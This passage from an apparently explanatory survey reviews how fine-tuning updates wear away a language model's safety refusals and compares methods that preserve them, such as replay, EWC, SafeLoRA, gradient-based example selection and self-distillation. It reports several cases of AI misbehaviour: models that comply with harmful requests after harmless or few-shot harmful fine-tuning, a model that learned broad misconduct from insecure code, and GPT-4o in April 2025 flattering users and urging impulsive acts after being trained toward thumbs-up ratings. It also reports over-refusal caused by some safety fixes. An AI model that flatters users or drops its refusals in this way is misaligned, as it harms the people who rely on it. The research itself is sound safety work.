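Without protection, the final attack success rate depended heavily on the order of the updates. For Llama, it ranged from 19.6% to 52.1% across the six possible orderings. Training on science questions raised Llama's rate only to 10.4% when it came first, but the rate averaged 47.7% when that training came last. Testing a single update can therefore miss much of the damage that the same data does later in a sequence. With DER++, both models ended below their original attack success rates in all six orderings.

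### Mixing safety examples into the customer's data

SafeInstr, one of the older methods that Alssum and colleagues used for comparison, adds safety examples to the customer's dataset and trains on everything together, which many providers would find the simplest approach. Lisa, another of the older methods, alternates between training on safety data and training on the customer's task. After training on harmless maths data, LLaMA-2-7B had an attack success rate of zero and a maths score of 19.6% with Lisa, compared with 0.5% and 22.0% with DER.

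Qi and colleagues had less success with mixing in 2023. Adding 250 safety examples to Alpaca reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of highly harmful replies from 31.8% to 21.8%. The rate was 19.7% with 500 examples and 22.1% with 1,000. All three rates were far above the original model's 5.5%. Alpaca has about 50,000 examples, so even 1,000 safety examples made up about 2% of the mixture.

The choice of safety examples seems to matter more than their number. Companies rarely publish the data they used for safety training, so anyone else who fine-tunes an open model has to find a substitute. Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, compared several substitutes, each making up 10% of the training data. The table shows the share of unsafe replies, averaged over five harmless tasks:

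| Safety data added | OLMo 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2.5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95% | 6.28% | 16.41% | 45.54% |
| BeaverTails | 14.01% | 31.60% | 42.21% | 43.42% |
| Aegis | 2.53% | 3.62% | 11.78% | 12.81% |
| Generated by the model itself | 0.50% | 0.58% | 10.70% | 13.68% |

Adding BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, made three of the four models much less safe than adding nothing. It contains harmful answers as well as safe ones, and Alssum and colleagues used its harmful part to contaminate their training data. The result may therefore depend on how carefully an engineer selects the answers.

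In Fang and colleagues' own method, the chat model writes safety-related requests and answers them. Another model checks the answers, and any unsafe ones are replaced with safe versions before the examples are added to the training data. These corrections teach the model to refuse requests it previously answered, so part of the improvement comes from new safety training rather than from retaining earlier training.

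Of the four models, only OLMo 2 has public original safety data. Replaying that data resulted in 0.60% unsafe replies, about the same as with the generated examples. Using the generated data lowered Mistral's accuracy on a medical exam from 56.9% to 52.7%.

### Restricting the weights instead

EWC and SafeLoRA need no safety examples during the customer's training, though EWC needs some beforehand to estimate which weights matter. SafeLoRA corrects the update after training. For each weight matrix, it computes V, the chat model's weights minus those of the same model before instruction and safety training. It then builds the matrix P = VVᵀ / ‖V‖, which emphasises the directions in which that training moved the weights. If the customer's update ΔW points in a sufficiently different direction from PΔW, SafeLoRA replaces it with PΔW.

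The results depend heavily on the model and on the threshold for how different the two directions must be before SafeLoRA replaces an update. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's tests, SafeLoRA reduced Llama's attack success from 38.3% to 20.3%, but raised over-refusal on the harder requests from 11.1% to 43.7%. At the same threshold, Mistral's attack success was slightly higher with SafeLoRA (72.4%) than with plain fine-tuning (69.6%). Changing the threshold so that SafeLoRA replaced every update lowered Mistral's attack success to 50.4% in one ordering, about where it had started. The tests did not measure how well the corrected models still performed the customers' tasks.

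Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, tested both methods on Llama-2-7B-Chat after updates on medicine, law and code. Their safety score averages refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness and freedom from social bias:

| Method | Safety score | Average task score |
|---|---|---|
| Before the updates | 91.4 | 38.2 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 43.6 | 62.7 |
| EWC | 52.1 | 59.4 |
| SafeLoRA | 61.3 | 57.8 |
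| 10% safety data mixed in | 64.8 | 60.9 |
| SafeAnchor | 85.2 | 61.4 |

EWC prevented less than a fifth of the loss in safety. Mixing in safety data did better than EWC and SafeLoRA on both scores. Alssum and colleagues also found an advantage for replay.

SafeAnchor combines several methods from earlier sections. It uses the Fisher information to find the directions in weight space that most affect the model's answers to 500 safety examples. It then removes most of each training step's movement along those directions. It also penalises changes in the model's output on the safety examples, and replays the examples if refusals fall by more than 5%.

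The safety scores call for some caution. Even with perfect results on refusals and bias, a model would need at least 74% on truthfulness to average 91.4, which seems high for a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023. The ranking of the methods may still hold, but the score is not a refusal rate.

### Very small updates

There is much less evidence about updates with only a few examples. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites earlier studies in which fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples severely weakened safety. According to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), some researchers searched for the harmless examples that do the most damage, so 100 examples chosen at random may do less.

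A very small update can also restore refusals. In *Safety at One Shot*, after each model had learned the customer's task, the researchers trained it for ten passes on a single harmful request with a short refusal. They selected this example from 256 candidates. These are attack success rates for models that had learned to summarise conversations:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After the one-example repair |
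|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1.5% | 30.9% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 45.2% | 18.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 33.9% | 10.3% |

The summarisation scores fell by at most 0.3 points. The repair also worked on GPT-4.1, a large commercial model from 2025. Fine-tuning on database queries had raised its attack success rate from 0% to 12.4%. Ten safety examples, the minimum that OpenAI's service accepts, brought the rate back to 0%.

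All three models in the table refused more harmful requests after the repair than they did originally, so the repair may have made them more likely to refuse requests in general. The main tests of helpfulness were the customer's task, a multiple-choice exam and a set of ordinary chat questions. None of these focuses on harmless requests that look harmful, where over-refusal would be most likely to appear.

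Refusals that a model learns quickly may not last through the next update. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) found in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* that a model learned to give a fixed refusal within about 100 training steps, as quickly as it learned to give an unrelated fixed sentence. They also compared fixed refusals with replies that explained what was wrong with each particular request. After further fine-tuning on harmless data, Mistral-7B's rate of harmful replies rose from 23.9% to 86.5% with fixed refusals, and from 10.5% to 70.1% with explanations. Explanations protected the model somewhat better, but most of the protection disappeared in both cases.

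None of these experiments tested whether replay, EWC or distillation preserves refusals during an update on five or ten harmless examples. Training on so few examples takes fewer steps, which should limit the damage. But few-shot updates often use higher learning rates and very small batches, and in Qi and colleagues' experiments both generally reduced safety further.

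## Which updates move a language model least

Replay and weight penalties protect a model's refusals by adding examples or a penalty term to the customer's training. An engineer could instead look for an update that does less damage, by choosing the training examples carefully or by training the model on answers it wrote itself. Much of the research on such updates starts from two explanations for why safety training is fragile.

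### Elasticity

In *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), Ji, Wang and colleagues propose that a fine-tuned model tends to return to the behaviour it learned in pre-training, the first stage, in which it learns to predict ordinary text. They call this tendency elasticity. Pre-training uses far more text than the later training that turns a model into a chat assistant, and in their theory the larger dataset influences the model's behaviour more.

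Ji and colleagues treat the model as a compressor. A token to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to encode, so a model that predicts a dataset well also compresses it well. Let D₁ be the pre-training data, D₂ the alignment data (which includes safety training) and D₃ a small new dataset. Under their theorem, the model compresses both older datasets less well as D₃ grows, and compression of D₂ worsens faster than that of D₁ by a factor proportional to |D₁| / |D₂|. If the pre-training data is 10,000 times larger than the alignment data, the fit to the alignment data worsens on the order of 10,000 times as fast. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

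The theorem assumes that the model fits all three datasets jointly, each weighted by its size. Real models learn them one after another, and because of catastrophic forgetting they usually retain the last one best. The experiments are therefore more persuasive than the proof. When Ji and colleagues fine-tuned chat models further, performance fell quickly at first and then much more slowly once the models had reverted towards their pre-trained behaviour. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pre-training data.

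Elasticity implies that an updated model should resemble its pre-trained version more closely than it did before the update. This prediction is more specific than that of ordinary forgetting, which can change a model in any direction.

### The safety basin

The other account concerns how far the weights can move before refusals fail. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024), Peng, Chen and colleagues randomly changed the weights of four open chat models and measured the attack success rate on 80 harmful requests. They scaled the changes to each layer, so a step of α = 0.1 changes a layer's weights by 10% of their overall size. Small steps left refusals intact. Beyond a certain distance, attack success jumped almost like a step, although the models still wrote fluent text. Ordinary abilities declined gradually. Peng and colleagues call the region in which refusals hold the safety basin.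 *AsFT* (2025) defines it formally as the set of bounded random changes that keep attack success below a chosen threshold.

To compare models, Peng and colleagues introduced the VISAGE score:

VISAGE = average of [100 − S(α)], over perturbed models with S(α) < 100

S(α) is the attack success rate in percent after a step of size α, drawn uniformly between −0.5 and 0.5. A higher score from the formula means a safer neighbourhood. The formula measures the depth of the basin better than its width because it leaves out perturbed models that answer every harmful request. If five steps give attack success rates of 2, 2, 2, 100 and 100 in one model, and 2 every time in another, both models score 98 even though the second has a wider basin.

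The score also depends on the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before each conversation. When Peng and colleagues removed the default system prompt from an early Mistral model, its score fell from 74.11 to 20.78.

In few-shot updates, five passes over ten harmful examples raised attack success on 520 requests from 0.2% to 85.2% for Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 2.5% to 89.2% for Vicuna-7B. Training on 100 harmful examples moved Llama further from its starting point with each pass until it left the basin. Adding 100 safe examples to the same harmful data kept attack success close to zero.

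Llama had the higher VISAGE score, and Peng and colleagues conclude that the score can measure the risk of fine-tuning in advance. But this comparison covers only two models, and their attack success rates after ten examples differ by only four points.

Refusals survive inside the basin by definition. The empirical findings are that the basin is flat and its edge abrupt, and both come from moving the weights in random directions. In a space of billions of dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to the path that training takes, so the edge may be much closer along that path.

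### Choosing examples by the size of their gradients

Neither account predicts which training examples do the damage. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested a simple candidate, the size of the gradient that each example produces in the original chat model:

Gᵢ = ‖∇L(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ₀)‖

Here L is the loss on answer yᵢ to request xᵢ, and θ₀ is the chat model's weights. Gᵢ is large when the model would have given an answer very different from yᵢ.

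They took Dolly, a collection of 15,000 harmless instructions and answers, and fine-tuned copies of two chat models on 3,000 examples each. One copy trained on the examples with the largest gradients, another on a random selection, and a third on those closest to the median gradient:

| Training examples | Qwen2.5 7B: attack success | Qwen2.5 7B: VISAGE | Llama 3.1 8B: attack success | Llama 3.1 8B: VISAGE |
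|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2.1% | 78.5 | 3.2% | 67.7 |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 48.8 | 15.1% | 48.9 |
| Random | 12.7% | 57.0 | 9.8% | 52.8 |
| Moderate gradients | 5.8% | 65.5 | 4.9% | 59.3 |

All three selections had the same number of examples from the same harmless dataset, so the large differences must come from which examples they contained.

High-gradient examples have short answers rather than unusual content. In a sample of 10,000 Dolly examples, Bach and colleagues found that answers averaged 11.5 tokens for examples with large gradients, 54.6 for moderate gradients and 201.7 for small ones. Many of the large-gradient examples were classification tasks or questions with a one-line answer. A chat model normally replies at length, so a bare "Paris" is an unlikely answer even when it is correct.

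Answer length may explain the damage in another way. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a theory that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply, where a refusal begins. If every token counts equally, the first five tokens supply about 43% of the training signal in an answer of 11.5 tokens, but about 9% in one of 54.6. Short answers would then concentrate training on the tokens where refusals are decided. Comparing high-gradient and low-gradient examples of equal length would help separate the two explanations.

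The selection method works on one batch at a time:

1. Compute the loss on each example and keep those within one standard deviation of the batch's mean, usually about 68%.
2. Compute the gradient size of each remaining example and find the median.
3. Train on the examples closest to that median, up to 20% of the original batch.

In a batch of 32 examples, about 22 pass the loss filter, and the model trains on six. The extra calculations raised the time for one pass over Dolly from 14.4 to 21.6 minutes.

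Clipping, a standard technique that shortens any gradient above a set length, is much less effective than selection. In a sequence of updates to Qwen2.5, the best clipping setting lowered average attack success from 36.7% to 31.2%, while selection lowered it to 10.2%. Clipping shortens the update steps, but the model still trains on the same short answers.

### Four updates in a row

Bach and colleagues then trained each model on four tasks in turn: Dolly, school maths, medical exam questions and reading comprehension. They used low-rank adaptation with one pass per task. They compared selection with three other methods: elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model's outputs, and O-LoRA, which keeps each task's weight changes at right angles to those of earlier tasks.

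The table gives attack success averaged over the four stages, and the average score on maths, medicine and reading after each of the last three stages:

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B: attack | Qwen2.5 7B: score | Llama 3.1 8B: attack | Llama 3.1 8B: score | Qwen3 4B: attack | Qwen3 4B: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 36.7% | 59.1% | 44.2% | 46.5% | 16.6% | 54.2% |
| Random examples | 31.1% | 58.9% | 31.9% | 46.8% | 11.8% | 55.0% |
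| KL penalty | 33.5% | 61.0% | 43.6% | 46.4% | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| EWC | 17.4% | 59.5% | 40.2% | 46.2% | 14.1% | 55.0% |
| O-LoRA | 16.5% | 55.7% | 23.3% | 47.9% | 6.8% | 58.8% |
| Moderate gradients | 10.2% | 60.9% | 18.3% | 46.4% | 6.0% | 58.1% |
| Smallest gradients | 8.4% | 60.1% | 13.3% | 44.5% | 3.0% | 56.3% |

Fine-tuning only on examples with moderate gradients made the models much safer than plain fine-tuning did, without noticeably lowering task scores. Using the examples with the smallest gradients made the models safer still but lowered task scores by 0.8 to 1.9 points. This drop is expected, since a model has little to learn from an example with a small gradient.

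EWC helped Qwen2.5 considerably and Llama hardly at all. Bach and colleagues' figures show a slight improvement for Llama on this test, although they write that EWC made it less safe. On HarmBench, a broader set of attacks, Llama's rate was 31.0% with EWC, 27.8% with plain fine-tuning and 5.0% with selection.

The results varied widely between stages. Llama's average of 18.3% has a standard deviation of 17.3 points, and O-LoRA's average of 23.3% has a standard deviation of 28.0 points, so the ranking of these two methods is uncertain. Task order also mattered, as Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found. In two other orders, attack success on Llama with EWC was 15.5% and 12.8% instead of 40.2%, while Selection stayed at or below 1.0% in both.

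Gradient selection can also reduce ordinary forgetting. Over the last two updates, Qwen3's maths accuracy fell from 76.6% to 40.4% with plain fine-tuning, but only from 69.9% to 61.8% with selection. The other two models showed no comparable benefit, and Llama's final maths accuracy was slightly lower with selection than with plain fine-tuning.

Another experiment suggests that most of the protection may come from the loss filter, which discards examples with unusually high or low loss. When the method kept 60% of each batch of Qwen3's data instead of 20%, attack success was 6.6%, almost the same as before. At that setting, about 68% of the batch passes the loss filter, and the gradient step removes only about one in eight of those examples. An engineer can apply the loss filter without computing per-example gradients.

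Bach and colleagues did not run two tests that a provider would need. They did not compare their method with replaying stored refusals, because they designed it for engineers who have no safety data. They also did not measure over-refusal, so some of the improvement may come from models that decline more requests of every kind.

### The evidence for elasticity

Bach and colleagues suggest that high-gradient examples damage refusals by reversing alignment training. To test this, they compared each example's gradient g with the direction from the chat model's weights back to those of its pre-trained version:

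r = θ_pretrained − θ_chat

The cosine between g and r was computed over the 1,000 weights that alignment training had changed most in a given part of the network. In the last layer, the correlation between gradient size and this cosine was between 0.18 and 0.41 in the highlighted parts. In the middle layers, it was close to zero.

These relationships are weak, since correlations of 0.18 and 0.41 account for 3% and 17% of the variation. The cosines also barely differ, averaging 0.104 for large gradients and 0.102 for moderate ones in one part of Llama's last layer. The effect appeared in different parts of the two models, and other parts of Llama's last layer showed none. The Qwen results come from the 7-billion-parameter model according to the main text, but from a 1.5-billion-parameter version according to the appendix.

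The sign of the correlation is a more serious problem. Gradient descent moves the weights against the gradient g, so if g points towards the pre-trained weights, the training step moves away from them. A positive correlation is therefore evidence against elasticity as the paper defines it. Bach and colleagues may have reversed the sign in their calculations without saying so, but the result as published doesn't support their explanation.

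Their measurements of the models' outputs support this explanation better. After training on high-gradient examples, Qwen2.5's KL divergence from its pre-trained version was 0.14, compared with 0.18 after training on moderate ones. Its divergence from the original chat model was 0.25, compared with 0.17. Llama showed the same pattern, so the high-gradient models had moved away from the chat model and ended up closer to the pre-trained one. Short answers could have caused some of this shift, if a pre-trained model also answers more briefly than a chat model. The selection method doesn't depend on the explanation, and Bach and colleagues call this part of the work preliminary.

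### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

If unfamiliar answers cause the damage, an engineer can replace them with answers the model might have written itself. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce answers that someone else wrote, whereas in on-policy reinforcement learning the current model writes several answers, a checker scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

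In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model, trained on maths, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct, with no penalty for moving away from the original model. They trained dozens of models with different settings and measured forgetting on six benchmarks of general ability. As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on these benchmarks hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised fine-tuning, most steeply after maths training.

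A small example shows why this might happen. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.6, the correct answer "4" with probability 0.3, and the equally correct "four" with probability 0.1. Keeping only its correct answers raises the probabilities to 0.75 for "4" and 0.25 for "four", which is a KL divergence of ln 2.5 ≈ 0.92 from the original. Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations that always use "four" would also make the model always right, but as the probability of "four" approaches one, the divergence approaches ln 10 ≈ 2.30.

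Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, this kind of reinforcement learning ends at the perfectly accurate model with the smallest KL divergence from its starting point. One assumption is that any mixture of two possible models is also a possible model, which isn't true of neural networks.

They then tested whether divergence predicts forgetting. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then trained it further only to tell even digits from odd ones, counting any even label as correct for an even digit. The divergence on the digits accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. Parameter changes weighted by Fisher information, which is essentially what EWC penalises, accounted for 58%, and changes in the network's activations for 52% to 55%. In the language models, divergence accounted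 for 71%.

This measurement needs only inputs from the new task, so a company could use it without keeping any old data. It also explains results that the choice of algorithm doesn't. When Shenfeld and colleagues gave the small network the correct labels that changed it least, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised training on answers from a model already trained by reinforcement learning matched that model's trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting old ones. A version of reinforcement learning that trained only on the model's correct answers did about as well as the full method, so learning from wrong answers was not the cause of the reduced forgetting.

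None of the six benchmarks tests refusals; the closest, TruthfulQA, tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The KL penalty in Bach and colleagues' experiments hardly lowered attack success, although a stronger penalty might have done more. A small divergence on maths problems therefore doesn't show that a model still refuses harmful requests.

### Self-distillation fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, which many customers don't have. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use example answers instead, but don't train the model to copy them. In their method, self-distillation fine-tuning, the same model is both student and teacher. The student writes an answer with only the question in its prompt, while the teacher's prompt also includes the customer's example answer. At each token of the student's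 answer, training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

In Learning without Forgetting, the teacher is the model before the update, which has not learned the new task, so distillation can only preserve old behaviour. In self-distillation fine-tuning, the teacher is given the solution, and its answers demonstrate the new skill in the model's usual style. On a tool-use task, Qwen2.5 7B solved 42% of the problems on its own and 100% with a worked example in its prompt. The teacher's KL divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model after supervised fine-tuning.

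The teacher's weights are a slowly updated running average of the student's. When Shenfeld and colleagues kept the teacher fixed, the student learned less, and when they used the current student as its own teacher, training became unstable.

These are the results for Qwen2.5 7B. The old score is the average on the same six benchmarks, where the original model scored 65.5%:

| New task | Original: new score | Supervised: new score | Supervised: old score | Self-distillation: new score | Self-distillation: old score |
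|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 32.1% | 66.2% | 53.4% | 70.2% | 64.5% |
| Tool use | 42.9% | 63.2% | 56.0% | 70.6% | 65.4% |
| Medical questions | 30.1% | 35.5% | 60.2% | 40.2% | 65.4% |

Models trained with self-distillation learned more on every task than those trained with supervised fine-tuning, and their average score on the old benchmarks fell by at most one point. Their instruction-following score fell further, from 74.3% to 66.8% after chemistry training, though supervised fine-tuning reduced it to 35.3%. When the researchers trained one model on all three tasks in turn, it kept each skill while learning the next with self-distillation, but not with supervised fine-tuning.

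Self-distillation depends on how well the model learns from an example in its prompt. On chemistry, it did worse than supervised fine-tuning with a 3-billion-parameter model, but four points better with 7 billion parameters and seven points better with 14 billion. *Continually Post-training Small Models via Synthetic Self-distillation* (2026) addresses small models specifically. Self-distillation also took about four times as long to train as supervised fine-tuning. Student models picked up phrases such as "Based on the text", which make sense only for a teacher that has a text in its prompt. The method struggled to teach behaviour very unlike the model's own, such as writing out long reasoning for the first time.

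Self-distillation looks well suited to few-shot updates, because one example can guide a new student answer on every pass. But Shenfeld and colleagues didn't test it with only a few examples, and their medical task alone had about 20,000 training questions.

They didn't measure refusals either, and other evidence on safety is mixed. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) used a similar method to make models less sycophantic, or less inclined to tell users what they want to hear. The sycophancy rate fell from 15.4% to 8.1%, compared with 11.2% after supervised training. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) also reports better safety and less damage to reasoning than with supervised methods. Both papers trained models specifically for safety, so their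 results don't show whether refusals would survive a customer's training on chemistry. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* is more relevant to that question. It reports that repeated self-distillation on harmless material can weaken safety training, apparently because small changes add up when each new teacher comes from the previous student.

### Harmful behaviour that a model learns

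A model can lose safe behaviour for reasons other than forgetting. It may still recognise that a request is harmful after it has stopped refusing, a distinction that *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) takes from earlier work. An update can also teach a model something new that generalises far beyond the training examples.

The best-known case is emergent misalignment. In 2025, researchers fine-tuned a model on a narrow set of insecure code examples, and it then behaved badly in response to requests unrelated to programming. A likely explanation is that the model learned a general disposition that fits the examples, such as acting against the user's interests, rather than just a habit of writing unsafe code. If so, the update worked as training normally does, by generalising from examples, which engineers want in other cases.

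An experimenter can tell learning from forgetting by training one copy of the model on insecure code and another on secure code of the same length and style. If both copies change equally, the cause is probably forgetting or the format of the answers. If only the copy trained on insecure code behaves badly on other tasks, the cause is what it learned from the examples.

The methods in this section offer no obvious protection against a model learning misconduct from its training examples. Selecting examples by gradient size removes those with an unfamiliar format, but insecure code can look much like the code a model normally writes. Measuring divergence on programming requests would not show how the updated model answers questions about other subjects. Self-distillation could reinforce the problem if insecure code in the teacher's prompt leads it to write more of the same. An engineer would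 have to check what the examples teach and test the updated model on subjects the examples don't cover.

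## Whether stable behaviour makes an updated model safer

A safety test evaluates one set of weights, so after an update its results apply to the new version only as far as that version behaves like the old one. This is the basic argument for treating stability as a safety property. The argument against it is that an update can preserve dangerous behaviour as well as good behaviour, and that retesting the new version may protect users better than keeping its behaviour stable.

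### How far an old test covers a new version

Suppose a model passes 3,000 safety tests without a failure, which puts its failure rate below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. An update then switches the response from safe to unsafe, or the reverse, on a fraction d of such requests. The new failure rate is at most 0.1% + d. If d is 0.01%, this limit is 0.11% and the old test is still nearly as informative, but a d of 2% raises the limit to 2.1% and makes the test much weaker evidence of safety. Changes of that size are common. In Sheng and Lu's comparison of two Qwen releases, 2.6% of the old model's correct answers became wrong even on school maths problems.

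To show that d is below 0.1%, the tester has to compare the two versions on about 3,000 requests and find no change, which is as many as a new safety test would need. For a classifier, however, the comparison needs no labels, so a phone can run both versions on its owner's photos and count the answers that differ.

Goodhart of IBM warns that a continuously learning model could behave differently for different users. If a million phone owners each add their own classes, the phone maker can't test a million classifiers. It can only test the update method in advance, on sample classes, and rely on that method to keep each owner's classifier close to the original.

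A 2026 opinion article in Mint argues that an evaluation before release shows only what a model could do on the day of the test. Regulators often estimate a model's capabilities from its number of parameters or the computing power used to train it, but a small model that keeps learning could become more capable than either measure suggests. The article cites a 2025 method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which a model writes its own training notes and trains on them to update its weights. With this method, a one-billion-parameter model went from solving none of the puzzles in a test to solving over 70%.

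### People and software that rely on the old behaviour

People who work with an AI system learn when to trust it, and an update can make that knowledge wrong. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studied this in a simple decision game. Players saw an AI adviser's recommendation and chose whether to follow it, so over many rounds they could learn where it tended to be wrong. The researchers then replaced the adviser with a more accurate version. When the new version made mistakes where the old one had been right, the teams could do worse than before.

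Suppose a system misreads every scan from one old machine, which supplies 20% of the total, and reads all the others correctly. A radiologist learns to accept the system's answers on the other scans and to read the old machine's scans herself, with 95% accuracy. Together they get 80% + 0.2 × 95% = 99% right. An update then raises the system's own accuracy from 80% to 90%. It now reads the old machine's scans perfectly but makes new mistakes on the others, equal to 10% of all scans. If the radiologist works as before, together they get 70% + 19% = 89% right.

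Bansal and colleagues define the compatibility of an update as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. This is one minus the flip rate as Sheng and Lu calculate it. On three high-stakes tasks, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, Bansal and colleagues found that ordinary training does not produce compatible updates. They therefore added a penalty:

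L = L_all + λ · L_kept

L_all is the new version's loss on all the training cases, and L_kept is its loss on the cases the old version got right. With λ at 1, a mistake on one of those cases counts twice as much as a mistake on any other case. Raising λ makes the update more compatible but can lower its overall accuracy. The researchers found settings that made updates both accurate and more compatible.

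A game is much simpler than a hospital, so the experiment shows that this harm can happen but not how large it would be in practice. People can learn which mistakes the new version makes, in which case the harm is temporary. It lasts longer if updates arrive faster than people can adjust, or if nobody tells them the system has changed.

Other software can depend on old behaviour in the same way. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a European think tank with support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, describes a hypothetical hospital with several connected AI systems. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery. Another monitors patients afterwards and raises an alarm if they get worse, with tighter limits for those the first system scored as high-risk. The risk system's maker retrains it on more recent patients, which improves its accuracy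 for elderly people. But the alarm system was validated with the old scores, and a patient whose score has dropped now gets looser limits. The alarm system may therefore perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models in its chatbot ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

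OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o involved new post-training, so they were not few-shot updates. Post-training consists of supervised fine-tuning on a broad set of example answers, followed by reinforcement learning. The company tested many small adjustments separately and then combined them in a single model.

The April update's changes were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data, and each had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. In its early assessment, OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. These ratings probably added to the problem because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

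Four kinds of checks failed to stop the release:

- **Automated tests of ability and behaviour** generally looked good, but none of those used for deployment measured sycophancy.
- **Safety tests** that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users.
- **A trial with a small number of users** suggested that they liked the new model.
- **Expert testers** did not explicitly report sycophancy, although some thought that the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

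OpenAI chose the positive results from the user trial over the testers' impressions and released the update. The trial was a weak check because its measures included user ratings, and training had just rewarded the model for earning good ones. A model that flatters people to get a thumbs-up would do well in both training and the trial.

The company finished the release on Friday 25 April and by Sunday had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so many people could have used the faulty version in those few days.

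OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to treating issues such as deception, hallucination and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is its testers' judgement. It planned to give hands-on testing more weight, offer some users an optional "alpha" phase before release, and announce small updates along with their known limitations.

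Fortune (2025) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who pointed out that the company's model specification has a section against sycophancy. OpenAI had therefore described the behaviour it wanted but had no release test for it.

The case supports stability in one respect, because a limit on how far the whole model may change can restrain behaviour that nobody thought to test. A new test covers only the problem its designer has in mind. Comparing the old and new versions on ordinary personal conversations might have revealed the shift without a test for sycophancy. But OpenAI wanted to change the model's personality, so the comparison would also have shown many intended changes, and a strict limit would have blocked those too. Some expert testers did notice a change in tone and style, and worried about that more than about sycophancy.

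### When the old behaviour is unsafe

A stability method doesn't know which behaviour is worth keeping. An update can have four outcomes:

| | The update preserves the behaviour | The update changes the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **Old behaviour safe** | The model still refuses a harmful request | The model starts answering it |
| **Old behaviour unsafe** | The model still gives dangerous advice | A safety fix works |

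Stability methods make the outcomes in the middle column more likely in both rows. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much of the old behaviour was safe. Let s be the share of requests that the old model handled safely, a the share of those that the update breaks, and b the share of the unsafe cases that it repairs. The share of safe responses then changes by

(1 − s) · b − s · a

Suppose a model handles 98% of requests safely, and an update fixes half of its unsafe responses but makes 5% of its safe ones unsafe. The share of requests handled safely changes by 0.02 × 0.5 − 0.98 × 0.05 = −0.039, a fall of 3.9 percentage points. An update that fixes half the unsafe responses still lowers this share if it breaks more than about 1% of the safe ones. If all failures are equally serious, preserving safe responses matters more than fixing unsafe ones in a model that is already mostly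 safe. But if the unsafe 2% includes help with making a weapon, fixing that may be worth many minor failures elsewhere.

In this example, a method that halved both a and b would halve the loss to about 1.95 points, but it would also halve the gain from a good update. Uniform stability can therefore limit the damage from a harmful update but can't make it beneficial.

In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's results, Dark Experience Replay kept Llama's attack success rate low but left Mistral's nearly as high as before, so Mistral was stable but not safe.

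Engineers can avoid this by choosing which behaviour to preserve. Bansal and colleagues' penalty protects only the answers the old model got right. Replaying approved refusals teaches good behaviour even where the old model behaved badly, as it did with Mistral. But someone still has to decide which answers to protect, and that choice can have side effects, such as the over-refusal that followed replay. Selective protection is clearly better than copying the old model in the few cases where an engineer knows the right answer. Copying remains useful for the many more requests that nobody has reviewed.

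### When the update is the safety fix

Safety fixes are often small updates. Suppose a company discovers that its model recommends a dangerous dose of a drug, and fine-tunes it on ten corrected answers. Distillation from the old model on questions about that drug would train the updated model to repeat the dangerous dose. Elastic weight consolidation would penalise changes to the parameters that the dangerous answer depends on, if the old model's other answers also depend on them.

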